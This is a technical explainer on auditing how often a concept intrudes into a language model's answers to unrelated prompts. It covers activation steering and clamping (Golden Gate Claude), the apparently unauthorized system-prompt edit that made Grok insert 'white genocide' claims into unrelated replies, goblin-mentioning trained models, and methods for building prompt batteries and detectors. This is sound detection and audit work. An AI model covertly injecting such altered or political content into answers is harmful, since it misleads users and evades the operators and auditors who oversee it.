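# Measuring how often a concept intrudes on unrelated prompts

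## What concept intrusion is and why it is measured as a rate

Concept intrusion occurs when a concept appears in a language model's response to a prompt that neither asks for it nor suggests it. For example, a user asks for a chocolate pretzel recipe, and the response mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. People can cause this deliberately by amplifying the model's internal representation of the bridge while it generates the response. A changed instruction can also cause intrusion, as can a tendency learned in training, such as the one that led OpenAI's models to mention goblins in their answers.

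Any user notices strong concept intrusion within a few questions, but when the intrusion is weak, each response looks ordinary. The only way to detect it then is to give the model many unrelated prompts, count the responses that contain the concept, and compare that count with the number expected without intrusion.

### Features, steering and clamping

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers who study the insides of these models often assume that meaningful concepts correspond to directions in the space of these lists. A direction that matches a recognisable concept is called a feature. For example, when a text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, the activations extend further along the bridge direction.

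Finding the directions is the hard part. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked for them in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the AI company Anthropic, where they worked. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

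Here x is the list of activations at one token, b is a constant, d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i(x) is how strongly that feature is present, which is zero for nearly all features. The largest set had about 34 million directions, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The sums accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so they leave out a fair part of what the model computes.

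Steering means changing the activations while the model writes. The usual way, given as a formula in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025), is to add a multiple of the concept's direction:

$$x' = x + \lambda\, d_i$$

The added term is the steering vector, and λ sets its strength. The direction can come from an autoencoder, but Templeton and colleagues also made steering vectors by taking the average activations on a few texts that contain a concept and subtracting the average on a few that do not.

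Clamping holds a feature at a fixed value whatever the input is. In the formula of *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a constant c replaces one entry in the list of feature strengths:

$$(f_1, \dots, f_i, \dots, f_n) \;\rightarrow\; (f_1, \dots, c, \dots, f_n)$$

The autoencoder then turns the edited list back into activations. If we leave unchanged whatever it failed to capture, as Templeton and colleagues did, the operation amounts to adding (c − f_i(x)) times the feature's direction. Clamping therefore raises or lowers the feature to c. In a pretzel recipe the bridge feature is zero, so clamping it to c is the same as adding c times its direction. The two methods differ only where the text is already about the bridge, because a steering vector pushes an already high feature higher, while a clamp holds it at c.

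### Golden Gate Claude

The feature that made the technique famous was one of the 34 million. Its strongest activations fell almost entirely on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, and its weaker ones on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues clamped it at every token and measured the clamp's strength in multiples of the feature's highest value on the autoencoder's training text. They mostly used strengths between −10 and 10. At around 100, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token endlessly.

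When asked about its physical form, the model ordinarily answers that it is an AI model and has none, but with the bridge feature clamped to 10 times its maximum, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. A less famous result from the same experiments is closer to concept intrusion. With a feature for transit infrastructure clamped to 5 times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

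In the same week of May 2024, Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude, a version with the bridge feature turned up, available on its public website for 24 hours. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, according to Anthropic's announcement. When asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car that cannot wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Independent users got similar responses. When the programmer Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate". The pretzel recipe also comes from Willison's *Golden Gate Claude*, which quotes a step where the cook pours warm chocolate over the "bridge/brick combination" and leaves it open to pedestrians.

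Anthropic wrote that the replies to "most queries" began to mention the bridge, but it didn't give a percentage. Its announcement also didn't give the clamp strength for the public version, which may or may not have been the tenfold setting used in the paper's experiment.

Others have since tried the method on models whose weights anyone can download. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to make Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fixate in the same way on the Eiffel Tower and found it harder than the earlier demonstration had suggested. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) reproduced the basic extraction and steering of features on Llama 3.1 but urged major caution about the larger claims of understanding and control. The evidence that steering can produce concept intrusion is therefore strong, but how accurately a feature's label describes what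 the feature does is much less settled.

### Grok on 14 May 2025

A year later the public saw concept intrusion in a product, this time without an announcement. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users who tag its account on the social network X. For several hours on 14 May 2025, it replied to all sorts of posts with passages about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that a South African court has dismissed. One user had asked how many times the television network HBO had changed its name, and another had asked what the baseball pitcher Max Scherzer earned. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics and got them, followed by a monologue about attacks on white farmers.

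The next day xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, that directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports the statement and compares the episode to Golden Gate Claude. The Grok episode came from an edit to the instructions that the operator places before every conversation, whereas Golden Gate Claude came from a change to the model's activations. Both produced the same symptom, and a reader could not have told from the replies alone which intervention had caused it.

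The public evidence consisted of screenshots and keyword searches. Engadget's *Grok gave X users its opinion on ‘white genocide’ in South Africa* (2025) relied on screenshots that users posted of the replies they had received. Ars Technica's *xAI’s Grok suddenly can’t stop bringing up “white genocide” in South Africa* (2025) reported that a search of Grok's replies for "genocide" or "Boer" returned "dozens if not hundreds" of off-topic posts, although many had already been deleted. To turn these counts into a rate, one would also need the number of replies Grok gave in those hours to posts unrelated to South Africa.

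A later researcher could try to calculate an intrusion rate from archived Grok replies. *Asking Grok* (2026) began with a random sample of 452,045 replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025, which covers the episode and more than two months before it. But it had to drop every pair of posts in which the question or the reply could no longer be retrieved, and somebody had been deleting the off-topic replies. Another collection of Grok conversations, *@GrokSet* (2026), treats its figure for toxic replies as a lower bound because moderators may have removed the worst ones before the data was gathered. An intrusion rate from such an archive would probably be too low for the same reason. A plain keyword count would err in the other direction, because it would include replies to people who had asked about South Africa. Some people surely had, since the United States had granted refugee status to a group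 of white South Africans that same week.

### Why a mild case needs counting

None of this delayed anyone in May 2025 or May 2024. There is no innocent explanation for discussing farm attacks in answer to a question about a pitcher's salary, and the next user also got an answer about farm attacks. Three questions are enough to settle such cases. Suppose that an unaltered model mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in 0.4% of its answers to unrelated questions (an invented figure that is probably too high). The chance that at least two of the first three answers mention it is then about 1 in 21,000.

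Now suppose somebody turns the concept up only a little, and the share of answers that mention a bridge rises from 0.4% to 1.2%. A person who reads twenty answers from the altered model has a 79% chance of seeing no bridge. If one does appear, it may well be in a harmless sentence, such as a comparison between teamwork and the cables of a suspension bridge. An unaltered model writes such sentences too, so reading this one closely won't show that it belongs to an excess.

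Researchers who steer models encounter mild settings but tend to pass over them. Templeton and colleagues tuned their steering vectors by reading the outputs, and found that too strong a setting gave nonsense and too weak a setting gave no meaningful change. But a reader could see no meaningful change even if the rate of intrusion had tripled. Labeling a single answer doesn't solve this either. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), another model labels each steered answer as normal, related to the concept or corrupted. At a mild setting nearly all answers are normal, so the effect has to be measured by counting how many are not.

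It is also uncertain what weak steering brings out first. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the Anthropic paper, argues that the bridge feature represents the bridge at very high activation, but that Anthropic's own automated rating judges a median text that activates it irrelevant to the bridge. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that when a small model was steered towards the concept "evil", the first apparent rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judging model had wrongly accepted as evil. Slightly amplifying the bridge feature might likewise first produce more mentions of fog or San Francisco.

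### Intrusion rate, natural rate and excess

The intrusion rate is the share of responses to neutral prompts in which the concept appears. A prompt is neutral if there is no reason to mention the concept in a good answer. The natural rate is the rate on the same prompts when nothing has amplified the concept. To estimate the rate, an investigator fixes a set of prompts in advance (a battery), collects responses, and applies a rule or a judge (a detector) to each one. Every response that the detector marks as containing the concept is a hit, and the estimated rate is the number of hits divided by the number of responses. A response that mentions the concept five times still counts as one hit.

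The excess is what the amplification has added, and it can be stated as a difference or a ratio. Suppose 1,000 responses from the unaltered model contain 4 hits and 1,000 from the amplified model contain 12. The difference is 1.2% − 0.4% = 0.8 percentage points, or one extra mention in every 125 responses. The ratio is 1.2 / 0.4 = 3. Both are correct, but they can give very different impressions, as a few more invented cases show.

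| Case | Natural rate | Intrusion rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare concept, strongly amplified | 0.4% | 80% | 79.6 points | 200 |
| Rare concept, mildly amplified | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8 points | 3 |
| Common concept, mildly amplified | 10% | 10.8% | 0.8 points | 1.08 |

The difference is the better guide to what users will encounter. The ratio can reveal a change in a rare concept that looks negligible as a difference, but a few more or fewer hits in the unaltered model can halve or double it, and it is undefined if that model produces no hits. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) planted concepts in a model's activations and recorded how often the model named them. The control rate was 0%, so only differences were available, but they still revealed a pattern that nobody would have found by reading transcripts. Steering throughout the answer produced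 more mentions than steering on the prompt alone at later layers, with no significant difference at most of the earlier ones.

### What an auditor has to work with

Anyone with access to the model's activations could look at the suspected feature directly. An outside auditor usually has only the served model, meaning the system under test as it answers through its public interface. If that interface returns only text, the auditor has to sample responses and count how many contain the concept, which takes many responses when the concept is rare.

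Some interfaces also return the probabilities the model assigned to several possible next tokens. These can reveal a change long before it shows in the text. If the probability that a pet's name begins with "Golden" rises from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, an auditor would need to count many thousands of names to notice, whereas one query is enough to read the probability. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* tracked such shifts as steering strength increased. But each probability applies only to one position after one particular run of words. It does not give an intrusion rate, because a concept can enter a long answer at many points and in many wordings.

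The third thing an auditor may have is a reference model, ideally the same model without the suspected change. Golden Gate Claude was easy to compare because ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet was available on the same website, so anyone could put the same question to both. For Grok, the nearest equivalent was Grok in the days before the change, when it was answering different people's questions in a different week of news. Without a reference model, the auditor can still measure the intrusion rate, but needs another source for the natural rate before concluding that the intrusion rate is raised.

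## Choosing prompts that do not invite the concept

The intrusion rate and the natural rate both depend on the prompts. Prompts about coastal holidays will produce lighthouses in any model, while prompts that ask only for sums will produce none, even in a heavily altered model. Auditors therefore need to choose the prompts first, and this is the step where they can most easily fool themselves.

The procedure for building a battery has six steps:

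1. Take real requests from a public collection.
2. Remove duplicates, scripted traffic and requests that make no sense on their own.
3. Sort the rest into groups by subject and type of task.
4. Draw the same number of prompts at random from each group.
5. Screen each prompt for neutrality, and replace any reject with the next one from its group.
6. Freeze the set before anyone sees a response from the served model.

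### Where the prompts come from

Real requests are safer than invented ones, because an auditor who is thinking about lighthouses tends to write prompts that either invite a mention of them or are very dull. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains just over a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains another million, from a website where visitors could talk to 25 different models. *ShareChat* (2025) covers five platforms, including Claude, Gemini and Grok.

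Two curated sets need less cleaning. AlpacaEval is a list of test instructions that steering researchers often use, and Tülu 3 is an open collection of training conversations. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 user messages from Tülu 3 to train models that mention goblins, and held out 1,000 prompts for testing.

Raw chat logs contain near-duplicate prompts and non-conversational traffic. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts had probably submitted in bulk. Individual users also repeat themselves. In the fiction requests studied in *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), the average user with at least two conversations sent repetitive or near-duplicate prompts about 42% of the time. If twenty prompts in a battery are variations on one person's story, the battery partly measures responses to that one story. A larger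 release of WildChat, with 4.8 million conversations, has such large spikes of non-conversational traffic that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the conversations from before September 2024.

An auditor can deal with most of this by keeping one prompt per user and removing near-duplicates. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) shows a way to handle the rest. It started with the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat, removed those that ended in an immediate refusal or carried a tag such as "adversarial" or "explicit", and then sampled at random from the remainder.

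Taking only the first message of each conversation also helps, because a later message such as "make it shorter" can be unclear without the earlier ones. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew 20 prompts at random from WildChat's unredacted English first messages of 10 to 100 characters. Anyone can apply the same rule, but its length limit excludes every request with a pasted document.

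### Sorting the prompts into groups

A random sample of prompts will be skewed in the same way as its source. Zhao, Ren and their colleagues classified 1,000 WildChat conversations and found that 61.9% asked for help with writing or other creative assistance and only 6.1% for mathematical reasoning. At those rates, a random sample of 300 prompts would include about 186 of the first kind and 18 of the second. In LMSYS-Chat, most questions concern coding and software. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring such logs, also shows a cluster of requests for Midjourney image prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat. The same model could easily have different intrusion rates on the two sources.

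Researchers usually sort prompts by subject by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm then places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each prompt to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. Zheng and colleagues used 20 clusters. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found 20 too coarse for the same data and used 150. It labelled each cluster from its 10 most central messages and added 20 random ones because the central messages were often nearly the same.

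Clusters of this kind mostly follow subject, so a request to fix a Python script and a request for a poem about Python programmers may end up in the same cluster. The auditor therefore needs a second label for the type of task, which a model can assign and a person can spot-check. It also helps to limit how many prompts within a group cover the same sub-topic. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026), an audit of the brands that AI search engines recommend, used 20 questions from each commercial sector and allowed at most two on any sub-topic.

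Drawing equal numbers from each group means that no single kind of request dominates, but the battery's overall rate is then not the rate that users meet. To estimate that, weight each group's rate by its share of real traffic:

$$R = \sum_g w_g\, r_g$$

Here r_g is the intrusion rate in group g and w_g is the group's share of traffic. Suppose the rate is 3% on writing requests and 0.2% on everything else, and three of ten equal groups consist of writing requests. The unweighted rate is 1.04%. If writing makes up 61.9% of traffic, as in the WildChat sample, the weighted rate is 1.93%. Either rate works for comparing two models on the same battery, provided the auditor chose it beforehand.

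### Three tests of neutrality

A prompt can invite a concept without naming it, so checking for the concept's name isn't enough. For example, "How do I drive from San Francisco to Sausalito?" doesn't mention a bridge, but a good answer would. Three other tests are better, though I would not trust any of them alone.

The cheapest is embedding distance. The auditor embeds every prompt and a short description of the concept, and computes the cosine similarity of each pair:

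$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the two texts are about nearly the same thing, and the auditor drops every prompt that scores above a chosen cut-off. This takes seconds for thousands of prompts and would probably catch the drive to Sausalito, but it can miss other senses of a word. "What are my options for a missing tooth?" is not about suspension bridges, yet a good answer mentions a dental bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, used such double meanings to make hard cases for concept detectors. A model listed phrases related to a concept, picked out the words with several senses, and wrote text using the wrong sense. An auditor can use the first two steps of that method to list the senses before screening.

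Embedding distance also misses a model's tendency to produce certain concepts on unrelated prompts, because it doesn't take the model's outputs into account. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four current models five bare requests such as "Write a story" and collected 20,000 stories. The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of them, even though "Write a story" is unrelated to lighthouses. Per million words, it was over 500 times as common as in a collection of contemporary novels.

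The second test is to ask people, or another model, whether a prompt's subject calls for the concept, lies close to it, or does neither. Only prompts in the last class go into the battery, and the auditor can save the close ones for the adjacent-cue method described later. This works better than asking whether a good answer could mention the concept. A good answer about teamwork could mention the cables of a bridge, and a good story could mention anything, so conscientious raters may reject every open request and leave only arithmetic problems. Raters can catch the dentist's bridge if they have the list of senses. But they judge what a good answer needs, so few would guess that half of all stories contain a lighthouse.

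The third test uses the reference model's own rate. The auditor samples, say, 20 responses to each prompt from the reference model and rejects any prompt with two or more hits. A prompt with a natural rate of 0.4% fails about 3 times in 1,000, while a prompt like "Write a story" almost always fails. The test is weak between these extremes, so a prompt with a natural rate of 5% still passes 74% of the time.

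If the auditor drops every prompt that produced a hit during screening and then estimates the natural rate from the same responses, the estimate will be exactly zero, and almost any served model will look amplified. The auditor must therefore discard the screening responses and estimate the natural rate from fresh ones. The auditor must not screen with the served model either, because rejecting the prompts on which it mentions the concept would remove the effect the auditor is looking for. Screening with a reference model that shares the amplification also removes the effect, but this is harder to notice.

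The three tests work best when run from least to most expensive. Embeddings filter the candidate prompts, raters judge those that remain, and the reference model provides a final check on prompts that seem not to invite the concept.

### Room for an intrusion

A neutral prompt is useless if it leaves the model too little choice in its answer. For example, "What is 17 times 23? Reply with the number only" is neutral for every concept except numbers, but mild amplification of a concept won't show in the answer. Prompts for stories, explanations or lists are more useful because the model can choose among many acceptable names, settings, examples, comparisons or items, so even mild amplification can change what it writes.

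A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If a response has m such places, and the concept has a chance p of turning up at each, the chance of at least one mention is

$$1 - (1 - p)^m$$

This treats the places as independent, which is not quite true but is close enough here. Suppose p, the chance of a hit at each place, is 0.04%, and an amplification triples it to 0.12%. With ten places per response, 1,000 responses contain about 4 hits before the amplification and 12 after. With one place per response, the expected counts are 0.4 and 1.2, so the auditor will most likely see one hit or none in either case. With no places, there can be no hits. A set of factual questions can therefore miss an amplification that a set of open requests would reveal. Mixing the two kinds of prompt keeps the ratio at three, but each prompt that leaves no room for the concept uses up a response that could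 have produced a hit.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the goblins in the company's models appeared in metaphors, where a writer has the most freedom. In Xun and colleagues' data, a small Qwen model mentioned goblins in about one in 1,300 responses to a fan-fiction request about video-game characters and Godzilla, and in about one in 42,000 responses to a question about the meaning of "get sandbagged". Part of that gap surely comes from the subject, since fantasy characters are closer to goblins than slang is. Those responses also stopped at 50 tokens, barely enough for an opening paragraph, so rates on full answers could be quite different. The auditor should use the same length limit for all models.

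A few factual questions still belong in the battery, because they reveal strong intrusions with very little ambiguity, as Grok's answers about HBO and baseball did. In the goblin models' training data, the response to a question about the time in Perth includes a piece of "ancient wisdom of the goblins" before it gives the time. The model that wrote this response had been instructed to include a goblin every time, and it did so even though the question left little room for one.

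### Conditions to vary

The same prompt can give very different rates under different settings. The most important setting is the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and which somebody had edited in the Grok episode. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which was set through a system prompt. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

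In experiments, the gap can be even wider. In one set-up, the goblin models of Zhao, Wu and colleagues mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the system prompt used in training and, on average, in 0.4% under other prompts. An auditor who never tried the training prompt would probably have passed them as normal. When the training prompt was the generic "You are a helpful assistant", the behaviour spread to other prompts. A Qwen model trained this way mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. An outside auditor can't know in advance which case applies, so they should run the battery with no system prompt, with a generic one, and with every personality the product offers.

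A persona can also invite the concept. One persona in that study is a homunculus born from alchemy, which is not a neutral setting for goblins. The neutrality tests therefore apply to the prompt and persona together, and the reference model must answer under the same persona.

Only 53% of the turns in WildChat are in English, followed by Chinese at 13% and Russian at 12%. Translating the battery is better than drawing new prompts in each language, because any difference in rates between languages then can't come from different requests. The translated prompts need screening again, since a word with one sense in English may have two in Russian.

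Keeping prompts neutral is harder in long conversations, because once a model has mentioned a lighthouse, the lighthouse is part of the context for the next prompt. About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn, and steering can behave differently as a conversation goes on. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered models over 20 turns and found that their method sustained the concept while others drifted. One solution is to count only the concept's first appearance. Another is to write the earlier turns in advance, without the concept, and measure only the last response.

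Coding tools are worth testing separately. They often have their own system prompts, and OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins while testing it in Codex, the company's coding tool. Code leaves less room for an unrelated concept than a story does, but the concept can still appear in comments, variable names, sample data and the explanation around the code.

Crossing all these conditions quickly multiplies the number of answers needed. Monaco and colleagues asked only 80 questions, but with four persona settings, web search on and off, ten repeats and three engines, they collected 19,200 answers. Running the full set of prompts in one main condition, specified in advance, and a fixed subset in the others is usually enough.

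### One battery for many concepts

Whether a prompt is neutral depends on the concept being tested, so a set of prompts that works for one concept may not work for another. Recipes are neutral for bridges but not for coffee. The questions used by Monaco and colleagues, such as which motorbike insurance to choose, would work for goblins, but they could not test whether an insurer's name intrudes, because a good answer has to name insurers. Their audit compares brands with one another instead. When OpenAI looked for other creatures that its models overused, it found that raccoons and pigeons were tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The idea of a neutral prompt hardly applies to some features of writing, such as em dashes. Xun and colleagues found at least one em dash per 100,000 responses on all 20 of their prompts, but found goblins at that rate on only 8.

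An auditor can reuse one battery of prompts for every suspected concept, because the responses don't depend on which concept the auditor later counts. Xun and colleagues sampled a billion responses once, labelled them for seven behaviours, and released them so that others could label them for more. Wu and colleagues likewise used one set of concept-free examples for all their concepts, with 70% of the instructions drawn from ordinary text, 15% from code and 15% from maths.

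A general battery works the same way. The auditor draws more prompts than any one concept needs, perhaps 400 where 300 would do, and stores every response. For each concept, a screening list marks which prompts are neutral, and the auditor calculates the rate from those alone. The list must be based on the prompts and the reference model's screening responses, never on the served model's stored responses.

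Storing the responses also lets an auditor measure placebo concepts, which nobody suspects of intruding, on the same responses with little extra work. It also helps when an amplified direction represents more than the concept it is named for. Xenos and colleagues made steering vectors from texts of which about 90% came from one topic cluster, and an ordinary averaged vector pointed largely along the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.85). Similarly, amplifying a lighthouse direction built from sea stories might also increase mentions of ships and storms, which an auditor could count in the stored responses.

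### Freezing the battery

Freezing means fixing the exact text of every prompt, the system prompts, the sampling settings and the screening decisions before the served model answers anything. After that, nobody removes a prompt because it later seems unfair. Someone can always find a plausible reason to drop a prompt that produced an inconvenient hit, and a few such decisions can create or erase a rise from 0.4% to 1.2%. An easy safeguard is to publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing the frozen material, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character.

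Steering researchers already keep their prompts fixed within a comparison. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tests every method and strength on the same examples for a given concept, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same 20 random AlpacaEval instructions for every strength of a feature. Twenty prompts are enough when the steering is strong, but far too few when it is mild.

Wu and colleagues also split each concept's ten instructions in half, chose the best steering strength on one half and scored it on the other, since a setting chosen for its results on some prompts will look too good on those same prompts. Auditors should take the same precaution when testing a suspicion. If a user became suspicious after noticing a lighthouse in an answer about tax returns, that prompt can't also confirm the suspicion, so it stays out of the battery.

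### A battery for a suspected lighthouse

Suppose users complain that a chatbot keeps bringing up lighthouses. The auditor takes first messages in English from WildChat, removes near-duplicates, keeps one prompt per user, and sorts the prompts into ten groups. The auditor then shuffles each group and takes its first 30 prompts. The examples below are invented, and the last column is a judgement about how freely the model can choose the content of its reply.

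| Group | Example | Room |
|---|---|---|
| Stories with a given setting | Write a story about two strangers stuck in a lift | Much |
| Explanations by comparison | Explain inflation to a child using a comparison | Much |
| Lists of ideas | Suggest 15 themes for an office party | Much |
| Speeches and letters | Write a toast for my sister's graduation | Much |
| Advice on work and study | How do I ask my manager for a raise? | Some |
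| Cooking and household | How do I get red wine out of a carpet? | Some |
| Factual questions | How do vaccines work? | Little |
| Coding | Write a function that sorts orders by date | Little |
| Rewriting and summaries | Make this paragraph more formal | Little |
| Maths and logic | What is 15% of 240? | Almost none |

Two of the 300 prompts fail the screening. The first is "Tell me a story", which was included in the story group by mistake, since it has no setting. It passes the embedding test, and the raters see no reason for a lighthouse, but 11 of the reference model's 20 stories contain one. If the other 299 prompts have a natural rate of 0.4% and this one has the 51.2% that Hamilton and Mimno found on average, keeping it would raise the battery's natural rate from 0.40% to 0.57%, and three in ten hits would come from this prompt. Its replacement is a request for a story about a family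 moving house. Since Hamilton and Mimno saw similar behaviour with more complex story prompts, the replacement must also pass the reference test.

The second rejected prompt, in the coding group, is "How can I make my web page load faster?" A good answer may well recommend Lighthouse, Google's tool for checking the speed and quality of web pages. Without the list of senses, a rater might think only of the building and accept the prompt. The auditor could keep it and rely on the detector to distinguish the tool from the building, but replacing it with a question about sorting a spreadsheet is simpler.

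Screening the 302 prompts takes 6,040 responses from the reference model. Hamilton and Mimno paid $180 for 20,000 stories from small models, and at that price the screening costs about $54. The auditor deletes the screening responses, then publishes the hash of the final file before sending the first prompt to the served model.

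## Deciding whether the concept appeared

Once both models have answered the battery, the auditor has to decide whether the concept appeared in each of thousands of responses. A story set in a lighthouse is easy to classify, but a paragraph about managers that calls a good mentor "a steady light on a dark coast" is harder. The auditor needs a written rule for such cases before counting anything, because at rates below 1% a handful of borderline decisions can change the result by as much as the effect being measured.

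### Presence, prominence and fit

A reader checking an answer about tax returns can judge whether it mentions a bridge, how much of the answer the bridge takes up, and whether the bridge is relevant. The intrusion rate requires only the first judgment, but many scores combine all three.

AxBench is a good example. To score a steered response, Wu and colleagues have a language model rate it 0, 1 or 2 on how well it incorporates the concept (c), how closely it relates to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). They then take the harmonic mean:

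$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

The score is zero if any rating is zero, so an answer that only discusses the bridge and ignores the question gets the same score as an answer that never mentions the bridge. This makes sense for finding a steering strength that leaves the model useful, but an auditor can't tell from the score whether the concept appeared.

The concept rating alone is closer to what an auditor needs, but it still mixes how strongly the concept appears with how naturally it fits. A 1 means that the response works the concept in "minimally or awkwardly", and a 2 requires "stronger and more natural integration". In their October 2026 paper on contrastive covariance steering, Xenos and colleagues report that human raters take "natural" to mean suited to the request, and so mark down the out-of-place mentions that steering is meant to produce. Their revised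 instructions keep the scale but add "Ignore whether the concept belongs there", and explain that "natural" refers only to how the concept fits into the sentences. Raters also judge fluency from the response alone, then relevance with the request in view, then the concept, each on a separate screen, and they can't go back.

An auditor measuring intrusion should follow the revised wording. None of the battery's prompts gives a reason to mention the concept, so the detector doesn't need to check whether a mention suits the answer. If it ignored mentions that did, it would mostly discard mild intrusions, such as the sensible comparison between teamwork and a bridge's cables. A hit is therefore any response with a concept rating of 1 or 2. It also helps to show the judge only the concept and the response, as AxBench does, so that the rating can't depend on whether the concept suits the request.

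Xenos and colleagues compared an automated judge, a Qwen model, with 23 people who rated 296 responses covering ten concepts. The responses came from four steering methods and an unsteered model, and the people and the judge ranked these five sources in the same order. On individual responses, the rank correlation between them (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation) was 0.548 for the concept, 0.548 for relevance and only 0.194 for fluency. On the 94 responses with more than one rater, people gave the same concept rating only 54.8% of the time. Gwet's AC2, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.508 for the concept, lower than the 0.780 for fluency and 0.796 for relevance.

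Those figures are probably too pessimistic for a concrete concept like a lighthouse. The judge used AxBench's original wording while the human raters used the revised wording, and some of the concepts were vague, such as "references to temporal states and experiences related to aging". An auditor also only needs to distinguish a score of 0 from a score of 1. Still, the figures are a good reason to have two people label the same hundred responses before trusting any rule.

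### Word lists, judges and classifiers

The simplest detector is a word list, usually written as a regular expression, a pattern that matches variants such as "lighthouse" and "lighthouses". It checks a million responses in minutes with little compute, and anyone can rerun it and get the same answer. It catches every literal mention but misses paraphrases, misspellings, other languages and proper names such as Eddystone. It also matches words used in the wrong sense. "Lighthouse" matches the name of Google's web tool, and "bridge" produces far more false matches because models often write about bridging gaps between teams.

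Word lists work best for concepts tied to a few words, which is why OpenAI could track goblin mentions with a list of creature words. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained five traits into a Llama model by altering 5% of the training data. They observe that specific words define their goblin trait, whereas cheerfulness and overconfidence are spread across a whole answer. Filtering individual words out of the training data worked less reliably against the diffuse traits, and a word list would probably detect them poorly for the same reason. Bhalla and colleagues used a GPT-4.1 judge to measure all five traits.

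A language-model judge can recognise a paraphrase, read other languages and distinguish the web tool from the building. It needs one call per response for each concept, so 10,000 responses with one suspected concept and five placebos need 60,000 calls. Judges can also be too lenient. In the steering experiment described earlier, one accepted "cold" and "sad" as evil. Their verdicts can change with the wording of the instructions or a new version of the model, so the auditor should freeze the instructions and the model version along with the battery.

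The third option is a classifier, trained on labelled examples to score a text by its embedding or by the activations it produces inside a model. The auditor doesn't need the served model's activations, because they can run its responses through any open model. Wu and colleagues compared such detectors on 500 concepts, using two Gemma models. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

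| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 |
| Linear probe (a trained direction in the activations) | 0.940 |
| Language-model judge | 0.929 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Classifier on word counts | 0.914 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 |

The classifiers are also cheap, since generating 144 examples for one concept cost less than a cent. But given the low score in the last row, auditors should not just look up a feature called "lighthouse" and use it as a detector. The feature's label seems to be most of the problem, since using labelled examples to choose the feature raised the score to 0.917. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) makes a similar case for steering, where supervised selection and labelling brought autoencoder features close to a fine-tuned baseline.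 Bhalla and colleagues also found that large autoencoders can split one behaviour into several narrow features. A detector that reads only one of them would miss part of the concept, so they group features that tend to activate together.

I would not choose a detector from this table alone. A model wrote the positive examples after being told to include the concept, so the mentions are more deliberate than a mild intrusion would be. Wu and colleagues note that word counts exploit statistical quirks of such text. AUROC doesn't give the false-positive rate at the cut-off the auditor will use. A classifier that averages over the whole response can miss a passing mention, because one sentence about a lighthouse barely changes the average of a 400-word answer. Using the highest token or sentence score avoids this but risks more false positives.

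### Counting responses or counting mentions

The intrusion rate is the share of responses that mention the concept. An alternative is to count mentions per thousand words, which can give a different result when the models write at different lengths. Suppose a model mentions a lighthouse once in every 75,000 words. If its answers are 300 words long, about 0.4% of them contain a lighthouse. If an update makes them 600 words long, the share rises to about 0.8%, although lighthouses are no more common in the text. An auditor who looks only at the share could mistake this increase for amplification.

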